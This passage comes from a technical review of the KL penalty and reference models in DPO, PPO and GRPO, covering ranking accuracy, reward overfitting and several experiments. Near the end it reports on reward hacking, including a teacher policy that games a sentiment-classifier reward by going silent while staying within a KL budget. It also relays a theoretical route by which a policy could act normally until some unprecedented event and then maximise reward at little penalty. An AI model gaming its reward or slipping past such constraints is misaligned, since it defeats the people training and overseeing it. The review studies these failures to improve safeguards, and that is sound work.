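| Stanford Human Preferences, training split | Reddit users; upvotes | 35–36% | 56–60% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test split | Reddit users; upvotes | 23–25% | 41–45% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | language models; synthetic labels | 66–80% | 57–95% |

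These ranges are narrow for such different models. GPT-2, by far the oldest of them, ranks 46.0% of the Anthropic test pairs correctly, and Llama 2 7B ranks 46.3%. On the Stanford data, every model scores more than ten points lower on the test split than on the training split, but scores on the same split barely differ between models. How people built the dataset therefore seems to matter much more than how good the reference model is.

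Preference training barely changes the scores either. On Alpaca Farm, Tulu 2 goes from 41.9% to 42.1% after DPO, and Zephyr from 41.5% to 42.1%. The chat version of Llama 2 scores 40.2%, slightly below the model it came from, which scores 42.1%. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned several models on the preferred answers and found no significant improvement. They don't find this surprising, since this training never shows the model which answers are worse.

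UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, and random guessing would put all four in the right order 4.2% of the time (1 in 24). The models did so only 1.2–1.8% of the time, so on this data their probabilities are a worse guide to quality than random guessing.

### Why longer answers look worse

Every token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, and annotators usually prefer the longer answer. If each extra token lowers the log-probability by about one nat, an answer that is 50 tokens longer has a log-probability about 50 nats lower, whatever its quality. This explains how a model can rank pairs correctly much less often than chance without having learned to prefer worse answers.

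Dividing by length brings most of the pair scores to slightly above 50%, which is still poor. On UltraFeedback it raises the share of correct orderings to only 2.1–3.5%, so length can't be the whole explanation there. Chen and colleagues report scores with and without this correction, but doubt that the corrected ones mean much in practice, because nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalised distribution. Language models generate text using the ordinary probabilities. DPO's reference margin also uses these, so the uncorrected scores are the right ones for counting pessimistic pairs, even though much of what they measure is length.

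For the same reason, the 46% figure doesn't measure the quality of a model's answers. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that they don't recommend using ranking accuracy that way. A model trained to classify preference pairs very well could still write badly. They study ranking accuracy because it motivated many preference-training methods, and because the DPO loss acts directly on the gap between the two answers.

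### How accurate could the models be?

Chen and colleagues calculated an idealised accuracy to find out how much of the failure is inherent in the objective. They took each pair's reference margin, added the correction that perfect training would give for the raters' actual votes, and counted the pairs that came out in the right order. They used Alpaca Farm because its individual votes are public.

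| Preference-trained model | Observed accuracy | Idealised accuracy, lowest / median / highest over five values of β |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 90% / 99% / 100% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 91% / 99% / 100% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 67% / 93% / 100% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 91% / 99% / 100% |

The idealised figures are hard to believe, so the gap between 42% and 99% is weak evidence of a large failure in training. The five values of β were 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10. A larger β means a smaller correction, so the idealised accuracy is lowest at β = 10. At that value, even a unanimous vote adds only 0.7 nats to the reference margin. For Zephyr to go from about 42% to 90%, roughly half of all pairs would need deficits of less than 0.7 nats, which would be very unusual for whole paragraphs of text.

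The median is for β = 1, where the largest possible correction is 6.9 nats. If the margins on Alpaca Farm have the same standard deviation as those Yang and colleagues measured on other data (47 nats), perfect training at β = 1 would rank at most about 47% of the pairs correctly. At β = 0.1, the figure would be about 51% if raters split three to one on every pair, and 89% if they were unanimous on every pair.

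The comparison also assumes that a model was trained on the pairs it is tested on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which datasets many of the models were trained on, because the training data isn't documented. A model that never trained on Alpaca Farm could fall short of the ideal there even if its training worked perfectly.

### How many pairs DPO corrects

A second experiment avoids that problem by checking rankings on the training data. Chen and colleagues ran DPO on the Anthropic conversations with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds each. They followed 1,000 training pairs and sorted them by whether the reference model and the current policy ranked them correctly.

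When Pythia 2.8B reached its lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had misranked, and had reversed some that it had ranked correctly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the gap between the two answers in pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to rise, when most developers would already have stopped training.

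Short training alone can leave most misranked pairs in the wrong order, even if the gradient weight fades only a little. Suppose DPO with β = 0.1 lowers the loss on every pair from 0.69 to 0.5. Each pair's margin then rises by 4.3 nats, and its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.39. If the reference margins have a standard deviation of 47 nats here too, only about 7% of the misranked pairs have deficits below 4.3 nats, so the policy would still misrank the other 93%.

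This calculation shows that a low flip rate can occur without a learning trap, but it doesn't rule one out. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Chen and colleagues searched over values of β from 0.01 to 10 but don't report which one they chose. With a β of 1 or more, the weight would fade after a few nats. Their plots show that the pairs a trained model ranks correctly tend to be the ones its reference already ranked correctly, which fits both explanations.

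Their examples of pairs that should be easy to correct have deficits of less than half a nat. In one, a user asks for heavy things to put inside a piano. The annotator preferred a reply beginning "Just call it a dumpster fire piano" to one that warned of damage to the piano and the user. The reference model favoured the warning by 0.26 nats, which seems reasonable. After DPO, the average loss on this pair was 0.86, above the starting value, so in at least one of the three runs the policy had moved further toward the warning. A pair is pessimistic when the reference model's ranking differs from a single recorded judgement, and that judgement can be wrong.

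(Some of the published examples need caution for another reason. In one "easy" pair, the reference model supposedly favours the winner by 676 nats, although the rejected answer is only a five-word question. Its tokens would each need a log-probability of around −70, so either the number or the printed text is probably wrong.)

### Does better ranking mean better answers?

Chen and colleagues also measured Pythia's win rate during DPO, which is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to the reference model's on 500 prompts from the training data. Early in training, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Later, as the policy's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

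The loss on held-out pairs was still falling when the win rate began to drop, so this was not ordinary overfitting. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the two answers too far apart damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. They also scaled the reference margin up or down, and the two measures moved together only when the reference had more influence than in standard DPO.

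For the learning trap, this means that correcting more pairs isn't a benefit in itself. A policy that overcame every deficit in its training data might well write worse answers than one that overcame only half of them. A case against the reference model therefore needs evidence about the quality of the policy's answers, as well as evidence that the reference model keeps pairs in the wrong order.

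### Newer models and reference margins

Two papers from 2026 repeated the count with Llama 3 models, and both arrived at nearly the same figure.

Yuan and colleagues calculated the reference margin of all the pairs, about 61,000, in the UltraFeedback training split. They did this for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on conversations, and that same version after further training with SimPO, a preference-training method that uses no reference model. The stronger versions had fewer pessimistic pairs, meaning pairs they misranked, but even the SimPO version misranked about 45%.

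Yang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a different version of UltraFeedback. They counted how often the tilted optimum would prefer the rejected answer, and got 45.5% at β = 0.1. Although this figure describes the state after perfect training, it is practically the same as the share of pessimistic pairs, because the reward changes the margins so little. On average, the reward adds only 0.20 nats to the margin, while margins vary by 47 nats. At β = 0.1, 0.20 nats corresponds to a reward gap of 0.02, and under the Bradley-Terry model an answer with that advantage wins 50.5% of comparisons.

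A reward model's raw scores need not be on the scale the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, so the true gaps may be much larger. If people clearly prefer the winning answers, perfect training at β = 0.1 would correct many more pairs than Yang and colleagues suggest.

### What share of pairs would the reference hold back?

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many pairs have a deficit large enough to seriously weaken the gradient before the policy reaches a tie, if we assume the margins follow a bell curve. A standard deviation of 46.7 nats and a failure rate of 45.5% then imply an average margin of about +5 nats. The gradient weight starts at 0.5, and the two columns below correspond to losing half and nine tenths of it.

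| β | Pairs whose weight falls below 0.25 before a tie | Pairs whose weight falls below 0.05 before a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | almost none |
| 0.05 | 28% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 23% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 42% |

These are shares of all pairs, not only of the pessimistic ones. At DPO's usual β of 0.1, close to a quarter of all pairs, or about half of the pessimistic ones, would lose nine tenths of their weight on the way to a tie. At β = 0.01, hardly any would. Yuan and colleagues tried both values when tuning DPO, so both are realistic choices. At the 0.7 that Cha and Cho used, nearly every pessimistic pair would lose that much.

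When a share α of raters prefers the winner, DPO stops raising the winner relative to the loser once the weight on the majority's verdict falls to 1 − α. The table's first column therefore also gives the share of pairs that would stay in the wrong order after perfect training if 75% of raters preferred the winner, and the second column gives the share if 95% did. At β = 0.1, 95% agreement would mean a failure rate of 23% rather than 45.5%.

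Real margins probably include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. The VPN pair in the Anthropic data, which has a deficit of 458 nats, would be almost ten standard deviations from the mean on this curve. The true share of affected pairs at β = 0.01 is therefore likely to be small but not zero. The spread will differ in other datasets, especially those with shorter answers.

More importantly, the table counts pairs that would lose their weight if training carried them all the way to a tie, and many runs stop long before that. A pair with a deficit of 60 nats that has gained only 5 when training ends still has a weight of 0.38 at β = 0.1. It stays misranked because the run was too short for such a large deficit, and the reference margin has so far had little effect on it. The shares are best read as upper limits on how much of the data the fading weight could hold back.

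One run by Yuan and colleagues comes close to testing this. They trained a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback for one pass with β = 0.01. At that β, a pair with a deficit of 47 nats still has a weight of 0.38 at the tie, so the gradient fades very little for most pairs. After training, however, DPO ranked only 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly. When they treated every negative reference margin as zero, the figure rose to 60.4%. The negative margins therefore made some difference, but about 40% of the pairs were still misranked without them.

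### Making the reference model worse on purpose

All these counts are for fixed reference models. Testing whether pessimistic pairs do any harm requires changing how well the reference fits the data. Yang and colleagues did this with their deliberately bad reference models, each made with the rejected answers from a different share of the preference data. They then ran DPO on the remaining pairs and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model. The win rates below are corrected for length.

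| Share of the data used to worsen the reference | Pessimistic pairs | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 17.2% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.5% |
| 40% | 60.1% | 16.0% |

Even deliberate training on bad answers raised the share of pessimistic pairs by only about 15 percentage points. If the spread of the margins stayed the same, the average margin moved by about 17 nats, which is small compared with their standard deviation of 47. This again suggests that whether a pair is pessimistic depends mostly on the texts, for example on their lengths.

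The table only loosely supports Yang and colleagues' claim that stronger corruption leads to worse performance, since the win rate is slightly higher at 40% than at 30%. They don't report a score for DPO from the original model under the same judge. Their main results give 25.1%, but that score comes from an older judge, which rated their own method considerably lower than the newer one did. It is therefore unclear how much the worsened reference model reduced performance.

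The design also changes several things at once. The worsened model is both the anchor and the starting policy, so DPO begins from a model that has just been trained to write bad answers. The share of data left for DPO also falls from 80% to 60%. A modified loss from the same paper scored 8 to 12 points higher with the same starting models, which suggests that the loss itself matters, but the design still doesn't isolate the effect of the reference margin.

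The same mismatch may also affect models that handle more than text. Yuan and colleagues cite MaPO, a method that drops the reference model to improve multimodal alignment, as a sign of this.

### Misranked answers and missing behaviours

Cha and Cho's argument concerns kinds of answer that a reference model has almost stopped giving, whereas ranking accuracy compares two particular texts. A model can rank a pair correctly even if it has almost stopped giving the preferred kind of answer, and it can misrank a pair even if it still gives that kind of answer regularly.

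Suppose a reference model responds to thanks with further advice 95% of the time and with "You're welcome." 5% of the time. The short reply has only one wording, so that text gets the full 5%, a log-probability of −3 nats. The advice can be worded in a vast number of ways, so a particular paragraph might have a log-probability of −200 nats. If an annotator prefers that paragraph, the pair has a deficit of 197 nats. This suggests that the reference model rarely does what the annotator wants, although it already does so 95% of the time. The DPO weight on this pair might fall to zero without the policy losing anything useful.

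A count of pessimistic pairs can miss behaviours that the reference model has practically lost. Suppose the model almost never refuses a request politely, and a pair consists of two polite refusals, the better of which is slightly more likely. The reference margin is positive, so the pair counts as correctly ranked, even though the model is very unlikely to produce either answer.

Most of the datasets are also unlikely to contain lost behaviours. Four language models wrote the answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and Anthropic's models wrote those in its helpfulness data, so a chat model would readily produce either answer in a typical pair. The Reddit replies in the Stanford data are more likely to include something that a given reference model would never write. But a low ranking accuracy on that data doesn't show whether the model would never write the replies or they are merely long.

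To detect a missing behaviour, a developer would have to sample many answers to the same prompt from the reference model and count how many show it. For the advice example, 100 samples would be plenty. A behaviour that appears in one in a million answers would probably not turn up, so the developer would need examples of it from another source.

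## Reinforcement learning with and without the penalty

Without the penalty (β = 0), PPO and GRPO have no learning trap, though they can still have a sampling trap. Running the same training with and without the penalty is therefore a fairly direct test of how much the reference model holds back. It also shows what the penalty protects against, which depends heavily on how reliable the reward is.

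The reward is most reliable when a program can check the answer. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the policy's final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. There is no learned reward model whose errors the policy could exploit.

### Mathematics problems with the penalty on and off

In *SAGE*, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) changed the penalty and kept the rest of the training fixed. They briefly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, to standardise its answer format. They then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps on 2,000 problems and tested it on 234 others from three sets of competition problems. They report pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct. Pass@256 roughly measures coverage, because even a rare way of solving a problem counts if it turns up once.

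| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO, β = 0.05 | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO, forward-KL penalty | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| BNPO, no penalty | 24.3% | 69.9% |
| DAPO, no penalty | 26.4% | 69.6% |

BNPO and DAPO are variants of GRPO that process rewards and select training problems differently. Lee and colleagues did not run either with an ordinary penalty, so only the GRPO rows isolate the penalty's effect.

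Removing the penalty from GRPO slightly lowered pass@256. The score should have risen if the penalty had been holding back useful rare answers, but the difference is fewer than three problems out of 234. The training settings also list a single random seed, so the five seeds behind each score are probably repeated tests of one trained model. These results suggest that the penalty made little difference at β = 0.05. That fits the tilted optimum, since a reward of 1 at this β can overcome a deficit of 20 nats.

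Removing the penalty substantially raised the reward during training. Lee and colleagues call higher training reward without better test scores "reward overfitting", and in places reward hacking. Overfitting is the better description, because the same kind of checker graded both the training and test answers. They cite gradients two to three times smaller without the penalty as further evidence that the policy had collapsed. But the penalty adds a gradient of its own, so removing it could shrink the total even in a healthy run. The gradients were already three times smaller early in training.

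In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried a much wider range of β. They trained the same base model with DAPO and no penalty until its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, peaked at 37% after 140 steps. They then continued training from that checkpoint with several values of β, using the checkpoint as the reference model. Without a penalty, accuracy began to fall at once. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it improved for a while and then fell too. With β at 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving.

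Some of the fall is probably noise, because a checkpoint chosen for its high score on a noisy test will usually score lower afterwards, even if the model has not changed. But the decline continued while the training reward kept rising, so the model was probably getting better at its training problems and worse at new ones. An ordinary penalty slowed the decline but did not stop it. The β of 1 stopped it, but also prevented further learning. This is unsurprising when the reference is the best model so far and a reward of 1 can multiply the odds of a better answer by only about 2.7.

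Huang and colleagues blame the direction of the penalty. Reverse KL averages over the policy's answers, so the penalty is small when the policy drops some of the reference model's good answers, as long as the answers it keeps were also likely under the reference. In their measurements, raising β reduced the reverse KL sharply, but the forward KL, which grows when the policy drops answers the reference gives, fell much more slowly.

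That explanation is incomplete, because their main runs used GRPO's form of the penalty. Shah and colleagues showed that this form has the same slope as a forward-KL penalty applied token by token, which should resist dropping answers. The runs with k2, the other common form, behaved the same way. Both results could come from a sampling trap in the penalty itself. Either form acts only on answers that the policy produces, so once an answer has become very rare, the penalty can hardly ever act to bring it back.

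In a footnote directly relevant to the learning trap, Huang and colleagues report in the same paper that performance deteriorated rapidly when they used the original base model as the reference instead of the peak checkpoint. The policy had already learned to solve problems that the base model usually failed, so it started ahead of its reference. Cha and Cho's argument about PPO applies best to this kind of case. However, the footnote gives neither β nor any scores, and at a β of 0.001 the penalty would be far too weak to explain a rapid decline.

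### Relaxing the penalty at a few tokens

A penalty can also do harm at only a few decisive tokens. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied such a case in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, using a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters. They trained it to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit sums. The reward was 1 for a correct final result and 0 otherwise. Before reinforcement learning, the model got 49% of sums right when both numbers had eight digits.

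Most of the model's failures came from a few places. While copying a number from one line to the next, the model sometimes closed the bracket after seven digits, as it had always done in training, and left out the eighth. Whenever it made this mistake, the final result was wrong. Vassoyan and colleagues call these places critical tokens. The model was noticeably less certain there than elsewhere, where it was almost completely certain.

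They used that difference to weaken the penalty selectively. For each token they computed a certainty score between 0 and 1, based on how evenly the reference model spread its probability over the possible next characters. They raised the score to the power 150 and multiplied the token's penalty by the result. A score of 0.999 leaves 86% of the penalty. At the critical tokens the score was about 0.13 lower than elsewhere, and a score of 0.87 leaves less than a billionth of it. This effectively removed the penalty at the critical tokens while keeping it for most others.

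The modified penalty worked clearly better than the ordinary one. It raised the probability of continuing correctly at the critical tokens and kept it high, whereas under the ordinary penalty that probability often fell back to its starting value. This is good evidence that a reverse-KL penalty can hold back a correct answer that the policy has already found. A shortage of samples probably does not explain the result, because the correct answer was not rare here.

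How far this result generalises depends partly on the size of the penalty. The coefficient was 5, and the maximum reward was 1. If the two terms had the same scale in the code, the ordinary penalty would let the odds of a correct answer rise by only 22%, which would take accuracy from 49% to about 54%. A much smaller uniform penalty, or none at all, might have worked as well as the selective one, but Vassoyan and colleagues report neither run. In a further test with nine seeds, the selective penalty's advantage was slight and the error margins were wide.

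Their method also depends on the reference model being unsure where it is likely to be wrong. They acknowledge that the method does not address overconfidence, which is the more worrying problem in a distilled reference model. If distillation has made the model almost certain of the common answer, the certainty score will be close to 1 and the full penalty will remain.

### Answers the starting model never gave

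Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could already do. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, summarise earlier studies, including an influential one by Yue and colleagues (2025), that compared trained models with their starting models at different numbers of attempts. The trained model does better with few attempts, but the starting model catches up and often overtakes it when both get hundreds or thousands. These studies have persuaded many researchers that this training mostly makes a model's existing solutions more frequent and loses some of the rarer ones.

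Deng and colleagues blame the reverse-KL penalty for this limit. To test this, they set aside the competition problems that the starting model had failed to solve in any of 2,048 attempts. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models with ordinary GRPO at β = 0.001, as a baseline for their own method. The table gives pass@1024 for this baseline.

| Model and test | Before training, all problems | After training, all problems | After training, problems missed 2,048 times |
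|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, AIME 2024 | 64.6% | 65.6% | 12.5% |
| 3B, AIME 2025 | 60.0% | 64.6% | 17.5% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 77.7% | 74.4% | 25.0% |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 64.6% | 65.7% | 16.6% |

The results in the last column don't fit their explanation well. In every group, the baseline, which has the reverse-KL penalty, still solved some problems that the starting model had missed 2,048 times. On AIME 2024, the larger model solved some of these problems but scored lower overall, so it must have done worse on problems it could solve before.

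These gains are weaker evidence of new abilities than they seem. A model that solves a problem once in 3,000 attempts has about an even chance of failing in all of 2,048 attempts. If training makes the solution ten times more frequent, the trained model will almost certainly find it. The problem then looks newly solvable, even though the starting model could already solve it occasionally. The problems were selected because the starting model missed them, so its score of zero was guaranteed. Drawing another 2,048 answers from the starting model would show how many of the misses were due to chance.

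The groups are also very small. The starting model scored 77.7% on 30 problems, so it solved at least 24 of them, which leaves at most six in the set it missed. One correct answer in 2,048 attempts counts as half a solved problem at pass@1024, so the 25% in the table could come from only three correct answers.

Some correct answers may not come from correct reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 2,048 attempts about 87% of the time. In an example that Lee and colleagues print for another purpose, a model trained with GRPO calculates the median of a list as 6 when it is 8, but still reaches the correct final answer of 236. A thousand attempts per problem give many chances for such accidents. Checking the reasoning as well as the final number would better measure what a model has learned.

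It is easier to settle whether the penalty causes the limit than whether the limit is real. The baseline that Deng and colleagues used had almost no penalty, because at β = 0.001 a reward of 1 can overcome a deficit of 1,000 nats. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, all three methods without a penalty ended slightly below the starting model at pass@256. A learning trap cannot explain a limit that persists at β = 0, but too few samples of the rare solutions or a collapse onto the common ones could.

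Keeping the penalty does not reliably preserve coverage either. On Minerva, another set of quantitative problems, GRPO with its penalty raised pass@1 from 13.5% to 17.0%, but pass@256 fell from 57.2% to 47.7%. This is by far the largest loss of coverage Lee and colleagues report. They did not repeat the test without the penalty, so it is unclear whether removing it would have made the loss larger.

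All of these runs used fairly small open models and at most about a thousand training steps, so they provide little evidence about what much longer training of larger models can achieve.

### Does reverse KL confine the policy to its reference?

Deng and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both give a mathematical reason why the penalty should impose a limit. If an answer is outside the reference model's support (the set of answers with a probability above zero), it is also outside the support of the tilted optimum.

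This is true, but a softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the argument does not apply to language models. Deng and colleagues illustrate their argument with a made-up reference distribution in which several tokens have a probability of exactly zero. To confine a policy strictly, a developer needs a different rule. For example, in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing the penalty with a limit that allows the policy to use only the tokens that the reference model ranks as most likely.

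Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical support never changes, and instead rely on what they call empirical support, the set of correct answers whose probability exceeds some small threshold. They cite a theorem by Wu and colleagues (2025) that training with a reverse-KL penalty cannot add answers to this set, and conclude that the usual algorithms are "fundamentally incapable" of expanding it.

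The two-answer example shows that the reverse-KL objective does not imply the theorem. If the threshold is one in 10,000, answer B is outside the empirical support of the reference model, because it starts at one in a million. At β = 0.05, the tilted optimum gives B a probability of 0.998, which is above the threshold.

The theorem's result depends on an extra assumption that the threshold is so low that answers below it are practically never sampled in training. If the policy never samples B, it gets no direct reward for B, and B may well stay rare with or without the penalty. Lee and colleagues attribute this trap to the penalty, but in the theorem it comes from the lack of sampling.

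The argument is stronger when a rare answer and a common one earn the same reward, because the tilted optimum then preserves the imbalance between them. In the paper's worked example, two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.999999 and 0.000001, and the rare one stays below the threshold at every positive β.

Even so, with a reward of 0 or 1, the optimum under the penalty preserves the mix of methods among the correct answers to a problem, so it should not make an imbalance worse. Lee and colleagues counted certain phrases in correct solutions to AIME problems and found that the mix changed after GRPO. Solutions that began by setting up variables and constraints rose from 46% to 60%, while proofs by contradiction went from 0.7% to 0.8%. Counting phrases is a crude way to identify a method, and the trained model may also have solved a different set of problems. But if the shift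 towards the common method is real, it came from how training samples and updates the policy.

### The case for the penalty when the reward is learned

Many tasks have no program that can check an answer, and training has to rely on a reward model. The penalty then has a different purpose, and the argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train the reward model on answers similar to those the reference model gives.
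2. The reward model makes larger errors on answers unlike these.
3. Training the policy to maximise the reward tends to find answers that the reward model scores too highly.
4. It is therefore sensible to distrust a high reward for an answer that the reference model finds very unlikely.

Zhang and colleagues designed puzzles that allow a fairly clean test, because a learned reward can be compared with a perfect one. The task is to combine three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6 and the target 24, a correct answer is 4 + 6 = 10, 10 − 2 = 8, 8 × 3 = 24. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model to solve such puzzles, had it write ten answers to each training puzzle, and trained a reward model on these answers, so the first premise holds by design.

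To measure the reward model's errors, they had the fine-tuned model write several answers per puzzle and used the reward model to choose one. The last column of the table shows the result when the true reward is used instead. The unfamiliar puzzles pair a target with a number count that never occurred together in training.

| Puzzles | Answers to choose from | Correct without choosing | Reward model chooses | True reward chooses |
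|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 43.5% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| Unfamiliar | 5 | 8.8% | 10.5% | 14.4% |
| Unfamiliar | 20 | 8.8% | 12.7% | 26.9% |

On familiar puzzles, the reward model captures about 90% of the possible improvement. On unfamiliar ones, it captures 30% with five answers to choose from and 22% with twenty. This supports the second premise, though that premise is about unfamiliar answers, not unfamiliar puzzles. The last two rows also weakly support the third premise, because having more answers to choose from helps the true reward much more than the learned one.

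The reason is partly statistical. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on 990 familiar answers and 3 on 10 unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar answer will get the highest score about three quarters of the time, although only 1% of the answers are unfamiliar. Picking the answer with the highest score is enough to cause this, even if nothing in the training aims at the errors.

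Zhang and colleagues ran PPO with β = 0, using either the true reward or a learned one. With the true reward, accuracy kept rising on both familiar and unfamiliar puzzles. With the learned reward, it rose for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting point, as the policy began to write kinds of answers that were absent from the reward model's training data. Since the only difference was the source of the reward, this is strong evidence for the third premise, at least in a small model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found a similar pattern with language models. According to *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), their policy was trained on an imperfect copy of a designated true reward, and as it moved further from the reference model, its true reward first rose and then fell.

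The fourth premise, that a low reference probability is a sign that the reward model is unreliable, is the weakest. A reward model's training data may include answers from people or from stronger models, as in several of the newer recipes that Lambert describes. The reward model may then score an answer accurately even though the reference model almost never produces it. This is particularly likely after distillation. A reward model trained on the larger model's answers will have been trained on kinds of answer that the distilled reference has lost, and the penalty will still discourage them.

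### Why the penalty may not be enough

Even if distrust is sensible, a developer still has to choose how much to apply. Zhang and colleagues found no good choice in their puzzles, because a strong penalty hindered learning and a weak one let performance fall. They do not report the values of β they tried, so a value in between might have worked. DPO was also difficult to tune. It needed a larger β to stay stable on familiar puzzles, and even at the best value it did no better than the fine-tuned model on unfamiliar ones.

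Cohen and colleagues ran into the same problem in a very different setting. When their policy found a way to earn a high reward, the reward outweighed an ordinary penalty. When they made the penalty large enough to prevent this, the policy learned little. So they replaced the penalty with a fixed budget that capped the total KL divergence from the reference model over a whole conversation.

In their experiment, a language model plays a teacher talking to a student. The reward is a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies are. The Mixtral base model plays the student and also serves as the teacher's reference model. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then mostly said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, which was apparently better than the teacher could reliably get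 by talking. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. A GPT-3.5 judge preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons, and to the 20-nat policy's in 89%.

The exploit incurred little total penalty because most of it came from the first few empty messages, which were unlikely under the reference model. After those, the reference model gave further empty messages a high probability, so each one added almost nothing to the penalty. Longer conversations therefore did not weaken the behaviour, even though the average penalty per token was smaller. A new style of writing may be penalised at every token, but a repeated behaviour that the reference model quickly learns to predict from the text so far can avoid most of the penalty.

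Cohen and colleagues think that the real conversations on which Mixtral was trained contain silent teachers much less often than once in 22,000 (10 nats). If so, the reference model overestimates how often people behave this way. A model that imitates people has to assign some probability to things they would never do, because it has too little data to rule them out. A policy can exploit that probability while staying close to its reference.

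They prove a much more general version for an idealised predictor that considers every computer program as an explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program predicts that people behave normally until some unprecedented event, then do whatever maximises the reward. Past data cannot be evidence against this program, since the event has not occurred yet. If the program is 100 bits longer than an accurate description of normal human behaviour, switching to the reward-maximising behaviour adds at most about 69 nats to the policy's penalty over its whole lifetime. More training data barely raises this limit.

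No real language model is such a predictor, and Cohen and colleagues say that their experiment confirms only parts of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but not for the reason the theorem gives, which is that it maximises the reward. The experiment is also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the policy had learned too little. Still, it shows that a policy can behave much worse than its reference while staying within what looks like a tight limit.

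The KL penalty offers some protection. Cohen and colleagues prefer it to a limit on total variation distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Under that limit, only the actions with the highest reward become more likely, which is the wrong result if the reward is faulty. A finite KL divergence rules out actions that are impossible under the reference model, but it protects less against actions that are merely unlikely. A budget of 10 nats would let the policy raise an answer's probability from one in a million to about 76%.

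### Telling a good rare answer from an exploit

That calculation is the same for a good answer and a harmful one. Suppose another answer, X, has the same reference probability as B, one in a million, and the same reward model score of 1, but people would love B and hate X. The tilted optimum depends only on the reference probability and the score, so it gives B and X the same final probability at every β. A developer therefore can't adjust β to recover B while suppressing X.

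Training can separate them only with information that neither number contains. The most direct way to get it is to have people read a sample of the answers with a high reward and a low reference probability, and to add their verdicts to the reward model's training data. This corrects X's score and leaves B's unchanged. It works only for answers that turn up in a sample, so it doesn't solve the sampling trap.

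Several separately trained reward models could also help. If they all score B highly but their scores for X differ, the high score for X is probably an error. Agreement is less informative, because models trained on the same data can share the same errors.

If the reference model was distilled from a larger model, a third source of evidence is each answer's probability under that larger model, which takes little compute to calculate. If the larger model gives B once in a thousand answers, B's rarity under the reference is mostly a by-product of distillation and a poor reason to distrust B. If X is as rare under the larger model as under the reference, distillation doesn't explain its rarity. But a high probability under the larger model does not prove that an answer is good. In the teaching experiment, Mixtral had not been distilled into a smaller model, and it still gave silence a high enough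 probability for the policy to exploit.

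## Changing the reference or the penalty

Most proposed changes to the reference model or the penalty would stop answer B from being held back in the two-answer example, as long as B appears in the training data. The table shows B's final probability at β = 0.1 if training reaches each method's best policy exactly. For methods that learn from pairs, the calculation assumes that 73% of raters prefer B, as a reward difference of 1 implies.

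| Change | Final probability of B |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary penalty or DPO) | 0.022 |
| Use an anchor that gives B one in a thousand | 0.96 |
| Reset the reference to the current policy once | 0.998 |
| Delete DPO's reference margin | 0.99995 |
| Delete it only on pessimistic pairs | 0.999 |
| Replace reverse KL with forward KL | 0.90 |

None of these changes adds B to the data, so they address only the learning trap. Addressing the sampling trap requires outside examples or a different way of exploring.

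### Lowering β first

Lowering β takes no extra work, so a more elaborate remedy should work better to be worth using. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) ran DPO on UltraFeedback, starting from two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral and one from the Tulu 2 family. They measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly.

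| β | Mistral, win rate | Mistral, pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2, win rate | Tulu 2, pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 51.3% | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 53.6% |
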